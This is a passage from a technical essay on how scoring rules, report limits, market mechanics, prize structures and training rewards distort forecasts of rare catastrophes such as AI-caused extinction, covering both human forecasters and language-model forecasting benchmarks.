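and when p is small the second term is very close to −p. Zero therefore beats honesty when

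−pL > p ln p − p.

Dividing by p and rearranging gives ln p < 1 − L, which is the same as p < e^(1 − L).

With L = ln 1000, the threshold is e/1000, or about 0.27%. To maximise their expected score, a forecaster who believes 0.28% should report 0.28%, but one who believes 0.26% should report zero. No forecaster with this aim should report a probability between zero and the threshold. The threshold is higher than the 0.1% at which the cap takes effect. Someone who believes 0.2% would not reach the cap by reporting honestly, but reporting zero still gives them a better expected score because they get a perfect score on the 998 occasions in 1,000 when nothing happens, which outweighs the risk of the full capped penalty.

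| Belief | Best report with a report limit of 0.1% | Best report with a penalty cap of ln 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0 |

The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100, 0.38%, is only just above the point at which this cap would turn it into zero.

A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.1% has only a small incentive to report zero. If the full range of the score is worth $1,000, reporting zero gains them about 14 cents, which many people would never notice. But an analyst who finds zeros in the data can't tell which forecasters meant zero, which reported it strategically, and which rounded to avoid decimals.

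Caps of this kind are easy to introduce by accident. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable environments for testing and training AI forecasters, computes its log loss with a probability floor of 0.001. If a program applies such a floor only to the probability of the outcome that occurred, it caps the penalty at ln 1000. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, a method for training language models to forecast, point out that adding a floor makes the otherwise proper log score improper. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) warns more generally that applying a nonlinear function to a proper score usually makes it improper.

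An easy repair is to apply the floor to the report instead of the penalty. The program scores any report below 0.1% as 0.1%, whether or not the event happens. All reports below the floor then earn the same score, so a forecaster who believes the risk is 1 in a million has no reason to exaggerate in either direction. They have no financial reason to be precise either, but the organiser can still record the number they typed, which would be lost under a limit on what they could enter.

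### Log scores and their infinite penalty

In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend log scores over the Brier score, partly because log scores are more sensitive to low probabilities. Log scores also punish false certainty more severely. A forecaster who calls something impossible and then sees it happen takes the maximum penalty under the Brier score, but can make up for it on later questions. Under a log score, the same forecaster "never recover[s]", because no number of good forecasts can offset minus infinity. They think this teaches the right lesson in a field where the worst mistake is to rule out a catastrophe that then happens.

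Some scholars hold that underestimating an existential risk is a much worse error than overestimating it, and that the score should penalise underestimation more heavily. Karger and colleagues reject this. They expect that altering proper scores would confuse and exasperate forecasters, and they want to keep accuracy separate from advocacy. They think the time to weigh the two errors differently is after forecasters have given unbiased estimates and before policymakers choose their priorities.

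That seems right for any change that makes a false report pay best. A forecaster who believes 0.4% and reports 3% because the score favours caution has given the policymaker a number that already contains a safety margin, and the policymaker may well add another. But a score can treat "yes" and "no" differently without rewarding dishonesty. *Who has the best probabilities?* gives an example for earthquake forecasting. With o equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

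o ln r + 1 − r.

A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports r expects a score of p ln r + 1 − r. The slope in r is p/r − 1, so the expected score peaks at r = p. For rare events this score works almost exactly like the log score, but for near-certain events, all reports close to 100% earn nearly the same expected score. Someone who believes 99% and reports 99.99% loses only 0.00005 in expectation, compared with 0.036 on the log score. This score would suit a panel on which everyone thinks catastrophe unlikely, but not one that included Yampolskiy, who thinks it nearly certain.

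The practical problem with infinite penalties is that people do report zero, as some forecasters in Friedman and colleagues' data did. One careless zero among hundreds of good forecasts would tie a forecaster for last with everyone else who had made the same mistake, leaving them no reason to put effort into the remaining questions. Nobody could collect an infinite fine, either. A nervous forecaster may also report a higher probability than they believe to avoid the penalty, which would bias the estimate upward.

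An organiser can avoid this by setting the report limit much lower. The largest penalty grows only with the logarithm of the limit, so moving the lowest permitted entry from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million only doubles it, from 6.9 to 13.8. There is therefore little reason to stop at 0.1% when the question is about extinction. The incentive to report very low probabilities accurately is still weak, as the p × M limit requires. If the difference between the best and worst scores is worth $1,000 when the limit is 1 in a million, a forecaster who believes 1 in 10,000 and reports 1 in a million loses about 2.6 cents on average.

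It is also possible to keep the penalty finite without either a limit or a jump. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a proper score for estimates of very rare outputs, which penalises errors towards zero more strongly and uses a small shift to keep the penalty for an estimate of zero finite. That score compares each estimate with a known true probability, so it can't grade a forecast of extinction directly. But the same trick works on the earthquake score. Adding a small constant s to both the outcome and the report gives

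(o + s) ln(r + s) − r,

dropping a constant that changes nothing. The expected score has the slope (p + s)/(r + s) − 1, so it still peaks at r = p, for every belief down to zero. With s = 0.001 the worst possible score is about −6.9, the same as under the cap, but nobody gains by rounding down to zero. Reporting 0.4% instead of 3% costs 0.031, nearly as much as on the ordinary log score.

The constant s must be smaller than the smallest probability the organiser cares about. At s = 0.001, someone who believes the probability is 1 in 10,000 but reports zero loses only 0.000005. At s = 0.000001, they lose 0.0004, about 75 times as much, and the worst possible score doubles to −13.8.

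### Why unlikely events stay expensive in markets

In a prediction market, the price serves as the reported probability. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so people read a price of 5 cents as a probability of 5%. Market prices have bounds too, most visibly from the smallest price step. If the exchange trades in whole cents, the lowest probability a trade can express is 1%. With steps of a tenth of a cent, it is 0.1%, the same as on Metaculus.

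The cost of tying up money often matters more than the price step. Suppose a contract on an AI catastrophe within four years trades at 1 cent, and a trader thinks the true probability is 1 in 10,000. To bet against the catastrophe, the trader pays 99 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if nothing happens. The trader is almost certain to earn 1 cent, but that is a return of only about 0.25% a year. If a savings account pays 4%, the money would earn more there.

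At that interest rate, a dollar in four years' time is worth 85.5 cents today. Even a trader who is completely certain that nothing will happen should therefore refuse to pay more than 85.5 cents for the contract against the catastrophe. The price of the catastrophe contract can stand anywhere up to 14.5 cents without giving this trader a reason to push it down. For a contract that lasts one year, the corresponding figure is 3.8 cents. In general, for an annual interest rate i and T years, a trader who believes p will not bet against the event unless its price is above

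1 − (1 − p)/(1 + i)^T.

A few enthusiasts, hedgers or people betting for fun can keep a price high when nobody has a good reason to sell to them, even though someone who cares only about profit would not pay 14 cents for a contract they think has a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying out. An exchange can remove most of this problem by paying interest on the money traders have tied up, but the price step and the fees remain.

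A long-dated market price for a disaster can therefore be 2% even when most of the people watching believe the probability is far lower. Karger and colleagues prefer polls to markets for tournaments on existential risk, partly because polls have tended to beat markets on questions that last months or years.

### Language models and the Brier score

Language models now make many forecasts, and the people who build and test them have mostly chosen the Brier score, sometimes including it in the instructions. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave twelve models 464 questions from Metaculus. The main prompt told each model to minimise its Brier score and to answer with percentages between 0.10 and 99.90. The Brier score gave the models the weakest incentive for accuracy near zero, and a model that followed the instructions could not answer below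 0.10%, or 1 in 1,000. Its lowest answers therefore could not show whether it distinguished 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

The score matters more when it is used in training, because reinforcement learning rewards a model's answers and adjusts the model to increase that reward. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the negative Brier score, which ranges from −1 to 0. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses the same reward for agents that search for information about live questions, and gives −1 to any answer that isn't a valid probability. Under this reward, forecasting zero when the evidence supports 1 in 10,000 lowers the expected reward by one hundred-millionth of the range per question.

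A log score would strengthen the incentive to estimate small probabilities accurately, but it wouldn't add the rare events missing from the training data. Ye and colleagues trained their model on 1,028 events. If each had had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, there would still have been a 90% chance that none happened. In that case, the model would have scored best by forecasting zero every time.

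Ye and colleagues also describe a subtler distortion that comes from the training algorithm rather than the score. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each answer's advantage over that average by the spread of scores within the group. This division causes the distortion because the spread depends on the outcome of the event being forecast.

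Suppose a model's answers cluster around 3%, which is also what the evidence supports. If the event doesn't happen, all the answers get almost the same Brier score, and dividing by the small spread magnifies their differences. If the event happens, the scores are about 32 times as spread out, and dividing by this larger spread reduces their differences. Non-events therefore get about 32 times the weight they should have relative to events. The formula that Ye and colleagues derive, without a small constant that prevents division by zero, then gives a new target with odds of about 1 to 1,045, or roughly 0.1%. As the answers fall towards this target, the imbalance grows and the target falls further.

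So a proper score can still train a model to call unlikely events impossible. Ye and colleagues drop the division and keep only the comparison with the average, so the incentive still favours honest forecasts. In their experiments, the division made probability forecasts worse but hardly changed how often the outcome rated most likely occurred, so a developer who checked only that hit rate could easily miss the problem. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns more generally that forecasts from models trained on outcomes can drift towards 0% and 100% after enough training, and suggests stopping early.

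Rankings have the same weakness as rewards. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) and *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) both rank models by their average Brier score. ForecastBench is also affected by the bounds of other platforms. In its original design, it scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by their distance from the latest crowd forecast on sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. If a price is stuck at 3% because nobody wants to tie up money, a model that copies the 3% gets a perfect score until the question resolves. Some models copy market prices. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, cites the benchmark team's finding that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market value on 26 of 122 questions when its prompt included that value.

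In 2026 ForecastBench changed its main measure to the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as one minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage, so that always answering 50% scores 50%. Good Judgment notes that this leaves the rankings unchanged, but this holds only because the index averages the Brier scores before taking the square root. Taking the square root on each question first would instead give one minus the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, which is the naive score that rewards forecasters for rounding small probabilities to zero.

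The index is easier to read but no more sensitive to small probabilities. When it was introduced, superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%. Suppose one question in a hundred concerned a 3% risk, and a forecaster at the superforecasters' level answered 0.4% to each of those questions. Their index would be about a thousandth of a percentage point lower, on average, than if they had answered 3%.

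A median score can completely hide a forecaster's worst errors. Someone who rounded every forecast to 0 or 100% and was right 51% of the time would have a perfect median Brier score. Lu reports that expert forecasters had a Brier score of 0.0225, far better than the 0.1352 of OpenAI's o3 model, but the experts' figure is a median across questions and o3's appears to be a mean. The experts' mean was 0.1573.

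AI systems have become very good at the questions these rankings contain. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the institute had to extrapolate from superforecaster predictions last collected in 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best AI forecasters with ten professionals on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. For the reasons above, neither result shows whether a model that puts the chance of extinction at 0.01% is better informed than one that puts it at 1%.

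AI models, however, could take a better test. Separating 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million takes 8,300 questions, which is too many for any human panel to answer, but ForecastBench already issues 1,000 every two weeks. A developer could assemble thousands of roughly independent questions about rare but countable events, such as particular accidents or extreme weather at particular places. It could then report the log score on those questions alone, with the lowest allowed forecast set at 1 in 10 million or less. A good result would show that the model can estimate small probabilities when there are records to learn from. AI catastrophe has no such records, so a model could pass this test and still badly misjudge that risk.

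## Setting the range for deaths, damages and dates

A forecaster who gives a 1% chance that AI kills at least a million people in some event leaves out much of what a policymaker needs, because a million deaths and the death of everyone both count as "yes". An organiser can ask for a quantity instead, such as the number of deaths, the cost of the damage or the date of an event. The forecaster answers with a distribution, which divides 100% of the probability among the possible values. The organiser must decide where the range of values ends, and learns far less about the probability beyond the range than within it.

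### Inside the range and past its end

On Metaculus, forecasters drag a slider to shape a curve over the range. The height of the curve at any point is the probability density, which is the probability of a narrow slice divided by the slice's width. If widths are measured as fractions of the range, a flat curve has a height of 1 everywhere. The log score is the natural logarithm of the height at the value that occurs, so a forecaster whose curve has a height of 3 there gets ln 3, or about 1.1.

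If the outcome is above the range's upper bound, Metaculus scores only the probability the forecaster gave to exceeding that bound, as it would for a yes-or-no question. The site doesn't collect a distribution beyond the bound, so forecasters gain nothing by considering how far above it the value might be.

Inside the range, Metaculus adds 0.01 to the height of every curve to prevent extremely bad scores. This spreads about 1% of probability evenly across the range, whatever the forecaster believes. Like the limits on reported probabilities for yes-or-no questions, it raises very small probabilities.

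How much the floor inflates the probability of extreme outcomes depends on the scale of the axis. Suppose a question about deaths runs from 1 to 1 million, and a forecaster gives a 1 in 10,000 chance to more than 100,000 deaths. On an ordinary axis, numbers above 100,000 fill nine tenths of the range, so the floor, which spreads about 1% of the probability evenly across the axis, gives them about 0.9%, or 90 times the forecaster's estimate. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, they fill a sixth of the range and get about 0.17%. If expected deaths are calculated from the recorded curve, the floor alone contributes about 5,000 on the ordinary axis and about 700 on the logarithmic one.

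The tool can also restrict the shape of the tail. Metaculus' *numerical question updates* describes a version in which forecasters could not set the out-of-range probability, because the software calculated it from the part of a bell-shaped logistic curve that lay past the end of the range. A forecaster might be confident that the answer lies about a fifth of the way along the range but see a 1% chance of disaster past its end. A curve narrow enough to express that confidence, with a scale parameter of 2% of the range, leaves about 4 chances in a billion billion past the end. To get 1% there, the forecaster would have to make the curve almost nine times as wide and give up the confident central estimate.

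### What 1% above a million deaths can mean

Suppose the upper end of the range is 1 million deaths and two forecasters each put a 1% probability above it. The first is thinking of an accident that kills 2 million people, and the second of human extinction, which would kill about 8 billion. If their curves match inside the range, they always get the same score. But the 1% adds 20,000 expected deaths to the first forecaster's estimate and 80 million to the second's.

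Most forecasters would have a spread of possibilities in mind rather than a single number. A common model for the sizes of disasters is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x deaths, once deaths have exceeded B, is (B/x)^a. A smaller exponent a means that very large disasters are less rare relative to moderate ones. The mean number of deaths beyond the end is B plus the area under this curve from B upwards:

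B + B/(a − 1) = aB/(a − 1).

This holds only when a is above 1; otherwise the area is infinite. But deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the table also gives the mean with every value above 8 billion counted as 8 billion.

| Exponent a | Mean beyond 1 million, no ceiling | Mean with a ceiling of 8 billion | Expected deaths from the 1%, with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 million | 2 million | 20,000 |
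| 1.5 | 3 million | 3 million | 30,000 |
| 1.1 | 11 million | 7 million | 69,000 |
| 1 | Infinite | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 0.41 | Infinite | 340 million | 3.4 million |

The last exponent, 0.41, is a published estimate for deaths from both wars and earthquakes. Hanson (2007) lists it in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* with exponents for other kinds of disaster, including 1.4 for terrorist attacks and 1.35 for floods. With an exponent below 1, most of the expected deaths come from the very largest events. In the last row, about 60% of them come from the 1 in 40 chance that a disaster that has killed a million people goes on to kill everyone.

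Hanson warns that these exponents hold only for the range of sizes in the data, and that some researchers prefer other curves. There are no past AI catastrophes to fit a curve to, so an analyst who turns "1% above a million" into expected deaths has to choose the exponent. Switching from the flood exponent to the war exponent changes the answer almost a hundredfold.

Damage in dollars has the same problem, and its upper limit is less clear. Hanson gives an exponent of 0.98 for losses from hurricanes and 0.41 for those from earthquakes. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the top severity level has no upper limit for either deaths or dollars.

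### When a date range ends too early

Suppose a question opens in 2026, asks when AI will reach some milestone, and has a range that ends in 2060. A forecaster puts 40% of their probability inside the range and 60% past it. Their median, the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached, is later than 2060, but the entry doesn't show how much later.

If the forecaster thinks the yearly chance is constant at about 1.5%, the median is 2072. If they would take failure by 2060 as a sign of a deep obstacle and lower the yearly chance to 0.1%, the median is in the 2240s. If they think there is a 55% chance that it never happens, they have no median date. All three views fit the same entry, which would get the same score whether the milestone came in 2061 or never.

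An analyst who records this forecaster's median as 2060 makes the milestone seem closer than the forecaster believes. A closed end, which allows no probability past 2060, can distort the estimate more. If the organiser cancels the question when the milestone hasn't happened by then, forecasters do best by entering a forecast that assumes it will. With the constant 1.5% chance, the best curve to enter has a median of about 2041, 31 years earlier than the forecaster's real median.

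An analyst can use the entry to report the probability by 2060 and every percentile below the 40th without guessing about anything after 2060. The forecaster with the constant yearly chance, for example, would reach 25% in about 2045.

### Scoring quantiles and whole curves

An organiser can avoid choosing a range by fixing a probability and asking forecasters for the quantile, which is the value that the outcome has that probability of not exceeding. For example, the 99% quantile of deaths is the number that the forecaster thinks deaths have a 1% chance of exceeding.

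Rewarding experts for reporting honest quantiles requires a scoring rule designed for quantiles. Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, points out that an ordinary probability score fails if the organiser fixes the probability and the expert chooses the value. The expert gets one payment if the outcome is at or below the chosen value and another if it is above, so they pick whichever end of the range secures the larger payment.

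For a quantile at probability β, the usual quantile score penalises the forecaster by β for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the report and by 1 − β for each unit by which it falls short. If F is the forecaster's probability that the outcome is at or below the report, raising the report by one small unit reduces the penalty by β with probability 1 − F and increases it by 1 − β with probability F. These balance when β(1 − F) = (1 − β)F, which means F = β, so the best report is the forecaster's true quantile. Kiefer's proof covers any increasing transformation of the scale, so the organiser can measure distance in powers of ten and give a tenfold error the same penalty at a thousand deaths as at a hundred million.

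This works only for forecasters who care about their average payment. A cautious forecaster who dislikes large losses may report something else. Kiefer's solution offers a single prize and draws a random threshold. When the threshold is above the reported quantile, the forecaster wins if the outcome is at or below the threshold. Otherwise the forecaster enters a lottery with probability β of winning. An honest report always gives the forecaster the better of the two chances, and because there is only one prize, caution makes no difference. But the organiser has to draw the threshold from some range, and that range still needs an end point. For deaths, that could be the world's population.

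The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates the whole distribution by adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. For each value x, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability that the outcome is at or below x and the result, which is 1 if the outcome was at or below x and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better. The CRPS can't be infinite when deaths have a ceiling, so it needs no density floor, but like the Brier score, it responds weakly to small probabilities.

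Suppose a forecaster believes the 1% of probability above a million deaths has the war exponent, 0.41, but reports an exponent of 2. This lowers the expected deaths from that 1% from 3.4 million to 20,000. Even if the CRPS covers every value up to 8 billion, the false report worsens the expected score by only about 0.06%. A weighted version of the score that counts only values above a million doesn't noticeably increase this percentage. If the range ends at a million, the false report doesn't affect the score.

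A log score on a curve that ran to 8 billion would discourage the same false report much more. The report would worsen the forecaster's expected score by 0.022, more than four times as much as saying 55% when they believe 50%.

### Why no proper score can reliably separate tails

Even the log score can give almost the same result to forecasts with very different tails. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove this for every proper score under mild conditions. For any true distribution, if a heavier-tailed alternative exists, some forecast with the wrong tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

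The proof mixes the two. Suppose the true tail has an exponent of 2, and a forecaster reports 99.9% of the true distribution plus 0.1% of one with an exponent of 0.41. Far enough out, the heavier part dominates, so the mixture also has an exponent of 0.41. But mixing in a small share hardly changes the expected score. Brehmer and Strokorb show that a share λ worsens it by at most λ/(1 − λ) times the amount the forecaster would lose by reporting the true distribution if the heavier one were correct. With the 1% tail used above, this bound is about 0.00002 on the log score.

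Asking for the exponent directly doesn't help either, because no score can make the honest exponent the only best report. Any mixture of the two distributions has the heavier one's exponent, 0.41. If such a score existed, reporting 2 would score better on average under the lighter distribution, and reporting 0.41 would score better under the heavier one. The difference between their average scores would change smoothly as the heavier distribution's share grew, so the two reports would tie at some mixture, even though 0.41 is the correct answer for every mixture.

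For deaths, the theorem matters less in practice than it may seem to, because it mainly concerns what happens infinitely far out in the tail, and deaths are capped at 8 billion. Without that ceiling, the mixture above has an infinite mean. With it, the expected deaths from the tail rise only from 20,000 to about 23,000. The weak incentives and scarce data are still a problem.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that the result still holds when several scores are used together. They suggest a two-part check that compares the tail directly with outcomes.

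1. For occurrence, count how often outcomes exceeded a high threshold and divide by the number of times the forecasts implied they would. The ratio should be close to 1.
2. For severity, take only the outcomes that exceeded the threshold and find where each one fell in the part of the forecast above it. If the forecast tails are right, about a tenth of the outcomes should fall in the top tenth of their forecasts, and so on.

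Allen and colleagues tried this on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. Two of the methods corrected the same weather model but used different curves for the rain. The logistic curve's average CRPS was about 1% better, but its tails were far too light. The other curve, a type designed for extremes, did well on the tail plots. Anyone choosing by CRPS would have picked the method that was worse at forecasting heavy rain.

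The highest threshold, 15 millimetres, was at roughly the 99.5th percentile, so about 400 outcomes would have exceeded it. There is no comparable set of AI catastrophes to test forecasts against. An organiser could still run the check on the same forecasters' predictions of floods or epidemics, if the forms collect a full probability curve for the largest events. With only a single probability for all outcomes beyond the range, the organiser could check how often such outcomes occur against the forecasts, but not how severe they are.

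### Taleb's objection and Tetlock's reply

Nassim Nicholas Taleb and Philip Tetlock have long argued about the difference between the probability of an event and the size of the loss it causes. Taleb is a former options trader who writes about extreme events, and Tetlock is the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters.

*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who predicts that the market will go up while betting that it will go down. The prediction and the bet are consistent if the likely rise is small and the unlikely fall is enormous. A record of good yes-or-no forecasts therefore doesn't show that someone can judge exposure to loss.

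Taleb compares the true expected loss beyond a threshold with a shortcut, which multiplies the probability of crossing the threshold by the loss at the threshold. For thin-tailed quantities, such as those that follow a normal distribution, the ratio of the true value to the shortcut approaches 1 as the threshold rises. For power laws with an exponent a above 1, it approaches a/(a − 1), the same factor as in the table. If large events become rarer but much worse, the expected loss can rise while the probability falls.

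Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) apply this to pandemics in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. They say pandemic death tolls have a tail exponent below 1. They call assessing tails through forecasting tournaments a "masquerade" and recommend extreme value theory, which estimates the shape of a tail from the largest past events.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the tournaments never had that purpose. The US intelligence community wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the question writers aimed for events with a 10 to 90% chance of happening. The paper treats the two programmes as complementary. Better forecasters raise fewer false alarms for the same number of correct warnings. In the paper's illustration, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats have a 16% false-alarm rate, compared with 31% for ordinary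 forecasters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers think Taleb's concern with ruin belongs to the separate question of how many false alarms a society should tolerate.

They also argue that nobody can do without probabilities. A society can't guard against every danger that someone can describe. Critics have told worst-case stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, for example, and deciding which stories to act on requires judging how likely they are, even if nobody writes down a number.

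Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefits of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and say nobody knows where the methods stop helping. For tail risks, they accept that organisers should collect continuous distributions and use scores such as the log score.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, reject the idea that the programmes are complementary. They add that a small error in a probability can become a huge error in the corresponding quantity. Under a power law with tail exponent a, the size exceeded with probability p is proportional to p^(−1/a). A tenfold error in p therefore changes the size about threefold when a is 2, and about 275-fold when a is 0.41.

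Taleb is right about the mathematics, and the example of a 1% chance of more than a million deaths shows how much it can matter. But the claim that skill with probabilities gives no information about expected loss is too strong. Expected loss beyond a threshold equals the probability of crossing it times the average loss beyond it, so a hundredfold error in the probability causes a hundredfold error in the expected loss unless an error in the average loss offsets it.

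The objection also depends on where the threshold is. "At least a million deaths" leaves the loss uncertain by a factor of 8,000. "More than 10% of humanity", the 2022 tournament's definition of catastrophe, leaves it uncertain by a factor of 10. Extinction leaves almost no uncertainty, at least counting only people alive at the time, so a yes-or-no question suits it well. It is still unclear whether anyone can estimate such a small probability, and the tournaments' successes on questions in the 10 to 90% range are little evidence that anyone can. Extreme value theory can't settle this either, because it relies on data from past disasters.

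### Leaving less of the tail unasked

The simplest fix is to leave the range open-ended and publish the out-of-range probability next to the median. Forecasters then don't have to fit extreme outcomes into the range, but the size of those outcomes remains unknown. For deaths, the organiser can go further and extend a logarithmic axis to the world's population, so that no outcome falls outside the range.

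A wider range makes the density floor a bigger problem. A floor of 0.01 spread over a logarithmic axis from 1 to 8 billion deaths assigns about 0.1% probability to outcomes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. It adds about 3.5 million expected deaths to the forecast, even if the forecaster thinks such outcomes are impossible. An organiser who widens the range should therefore also lower the floor to a millionth or less.

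Another option is to ask for the probability of exceeding each of several thresholds on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the forecaster who gave 1% for more than a million deaths also gives 0.4% for more than 10 million, 0.15% for more than 100 million, 0.05% for more than a billion and 0.02% for everyone dying. Subtracting each answer from the one before gives the probability of each band. The table shows that probability multiplied by the smallest and largest number of deaths in the band.

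| Deaths | Probability | Lowest contribution to expected deaths | Highest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 million | 0.6% | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 10 to 100 million | 0.25% | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 0.1% | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1 to 8 billion | 0.03% | 300,000 | 2.4 million |
| Everyone | 0.02% | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| Total | 1% | 2.0 million | 5.3 million |

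With only the 1% answer, expected deaths could be anywhere from 10,000 to 80 million. Four more answers narrow this to between 2.0 and 5.3 million, without assuming anything about the shape of the tail. But much of the total now depends on the 0.02% answer, so the form has to accept answers that small and the score has to reward care with them. The list of thresholds may also influence the answers, as the list of comparison risks may have in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

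Karger and colleagues propose a tool that lets forecasters choose their own cut-off points instead. The organiser sets probabilities, such as 1% and 0.1%, and for each one the forecaster gives the number of deaths they think has that chance of being exceeded. These numbers are quantiles, so the organiser can use the quantile score to reward honest answers. Nobody has to guess in advance which death tolls will be of interest, and the form contains none that could influence the forecaster.

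The smallest probability on the list now acts as the bound. If the list stops at 0.1%, the forecaster in the table would answer somewhere between 100 million and 1 billion deaths, and their 0.02% for extinction would not show up. Adding 0.01% to the list would reveal it, because their answer at that probability would be the whole population. The organiser can also ask how many deaths the forecaster would expect, on average, if the toll passed their last cut-off. No score can reward an honest answer to that question alone, but Brehmer and Strokorb point out that a score can reward honesty when the forecaster reports both the cut-off and the average.

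## Turning scores into prizes

A proper score encourages honesty only if forecasters care about their average score. An organiser can make them care by paying everyone a fixed amount per point. But one large prize attracts more attention and needs only one payment. Witkowski and colleagues doubt that the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, would have made the news without its $1 million reward.

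If prize money rises linearly as scores improve, the forecast with the best average score also earns the most on average. If the payout curves or jumps, a different forecast may earn more. For example, an organiser might pay a bonus for any Brier score below 0.001 on a question about a catastrophe. A forecaster who believes the probability is 5% and reports it scores 0.0025 if nothing happens, so they can never get the bonus. If they reported 3% instead, they would have a 95% chance of getting it by their own estimate.

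A rule that never charges forecasters for bad scores also makes the payment nonlinear in the score. Suppose an organiser takes the difference between a forecaster's log score and the rivals' average, multiplies it by 100, and pays that many dollars if the result is positive. The rivals all report 5%. A forecaster who also believes the risk is 5% gets nothing for reporting it, whether or not the catastrophe happens. Reporting 0.1% instead earns about $5 if it doesn't happen. If it does, the formula gives a loss of $391, but the organiser doesn't collect it. The forecaster therefore expects to gain $4.78 by reporting 0.1%, but would expect to lose $14.78 if the organiser collected losses.

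### Ten forecasters and one prize

Ten forecasters all believe a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening. The forecaster with the best score wins a prize, and forecasters who tie for best split it. If all ten report 5%, each gets a tenth. If one reports 0% instead, that forecaster has the best score whenever there is no catastrophe, and so wins the whole prize 95% of the time.

The other nine can work this out too. If all ten report 0, each again gets a tenth of the prize. Anyone who then moves up to 5% wins alone if the catastrophe happens and gets nothing if it doesn't. That means giving up a 10% share for a 5% chance of the whole prize, which might be impossible to collect after a catastrophe. So all ten keep reporting 0, even though none of them believes it.

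If n forecasters all believe p and report 0, each can expect 1/n of the prize. A forecaster who moves up can expect p of it instead, so everyone stays at 0 as long as p is below 1/n. With forty forecasters who believe 5%, the share from staying is only 2.5%, so someone gains by moving up. That forecaster should report 100% rather than 5%, because they can win only if the catastrophe happens, and they would then have to beat anyone else who had moved up. Nobody gains by switching once two forecasters report 100% and 38 report 0. Each of the two then has half of a 5% chance, and each of the 38 has a thirty-eighth of a 95% chance, which are both 2.5%. The mean report is 5%, which happens to match the forecasters' belief, but the median is 0 and nobody has reported what they believe. If they believed 1 in 10,000, nobody would have a reason to leave 0 unless there were more than 10,000 forecasters.

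A better scoring rule wouldn't help. On a single yes-or-no question, the Brier and log scores rank forecasters in the same order, because the report closer to the outcome always scores better. Setting a minimum report of 0.1% would only raise all ten forecasters' reports from 0 to 0.1%.

Forecasters rarely know that they all agree, as these ten do, but the problem remains when they disagree. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters who think an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the 80% forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they instead report more than 90%, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

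Even forecasters who receive their full score may want to beat each other. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled two such forecasters and found that they should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 100%. Even a weak wish to win can be enough. Suppose two forecasters who both believe 5% each earn $1,000 times one minus their Brier score, and the one with the better score gets a bonus. If both report 0, a forecaster who switches to an honest 5% gains $2.50 in expected pay from the score, but their chance of the bonus falls from 50% to 5%. A bonus of $6 is therefore enough to keep both at 0.

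Lichtendahl and Winkler also show how a decision maker can correct competing forecasters' reports, but no correction can recover the beliefs behind ten reports of zero.

### Exaggeration, hedging and luck in longer contests

Some contestants optimise for the prize. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a data science competition platform, to predict US college basketball games. In an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, he said he modelled both the games and the other entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

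Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a forecaster who knows the true distribution behind every question and competes with 30 others on five numeric questions. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one answer, and 17.3% when distorting two. With more than about ten questions, distorting a single answer helped much less.

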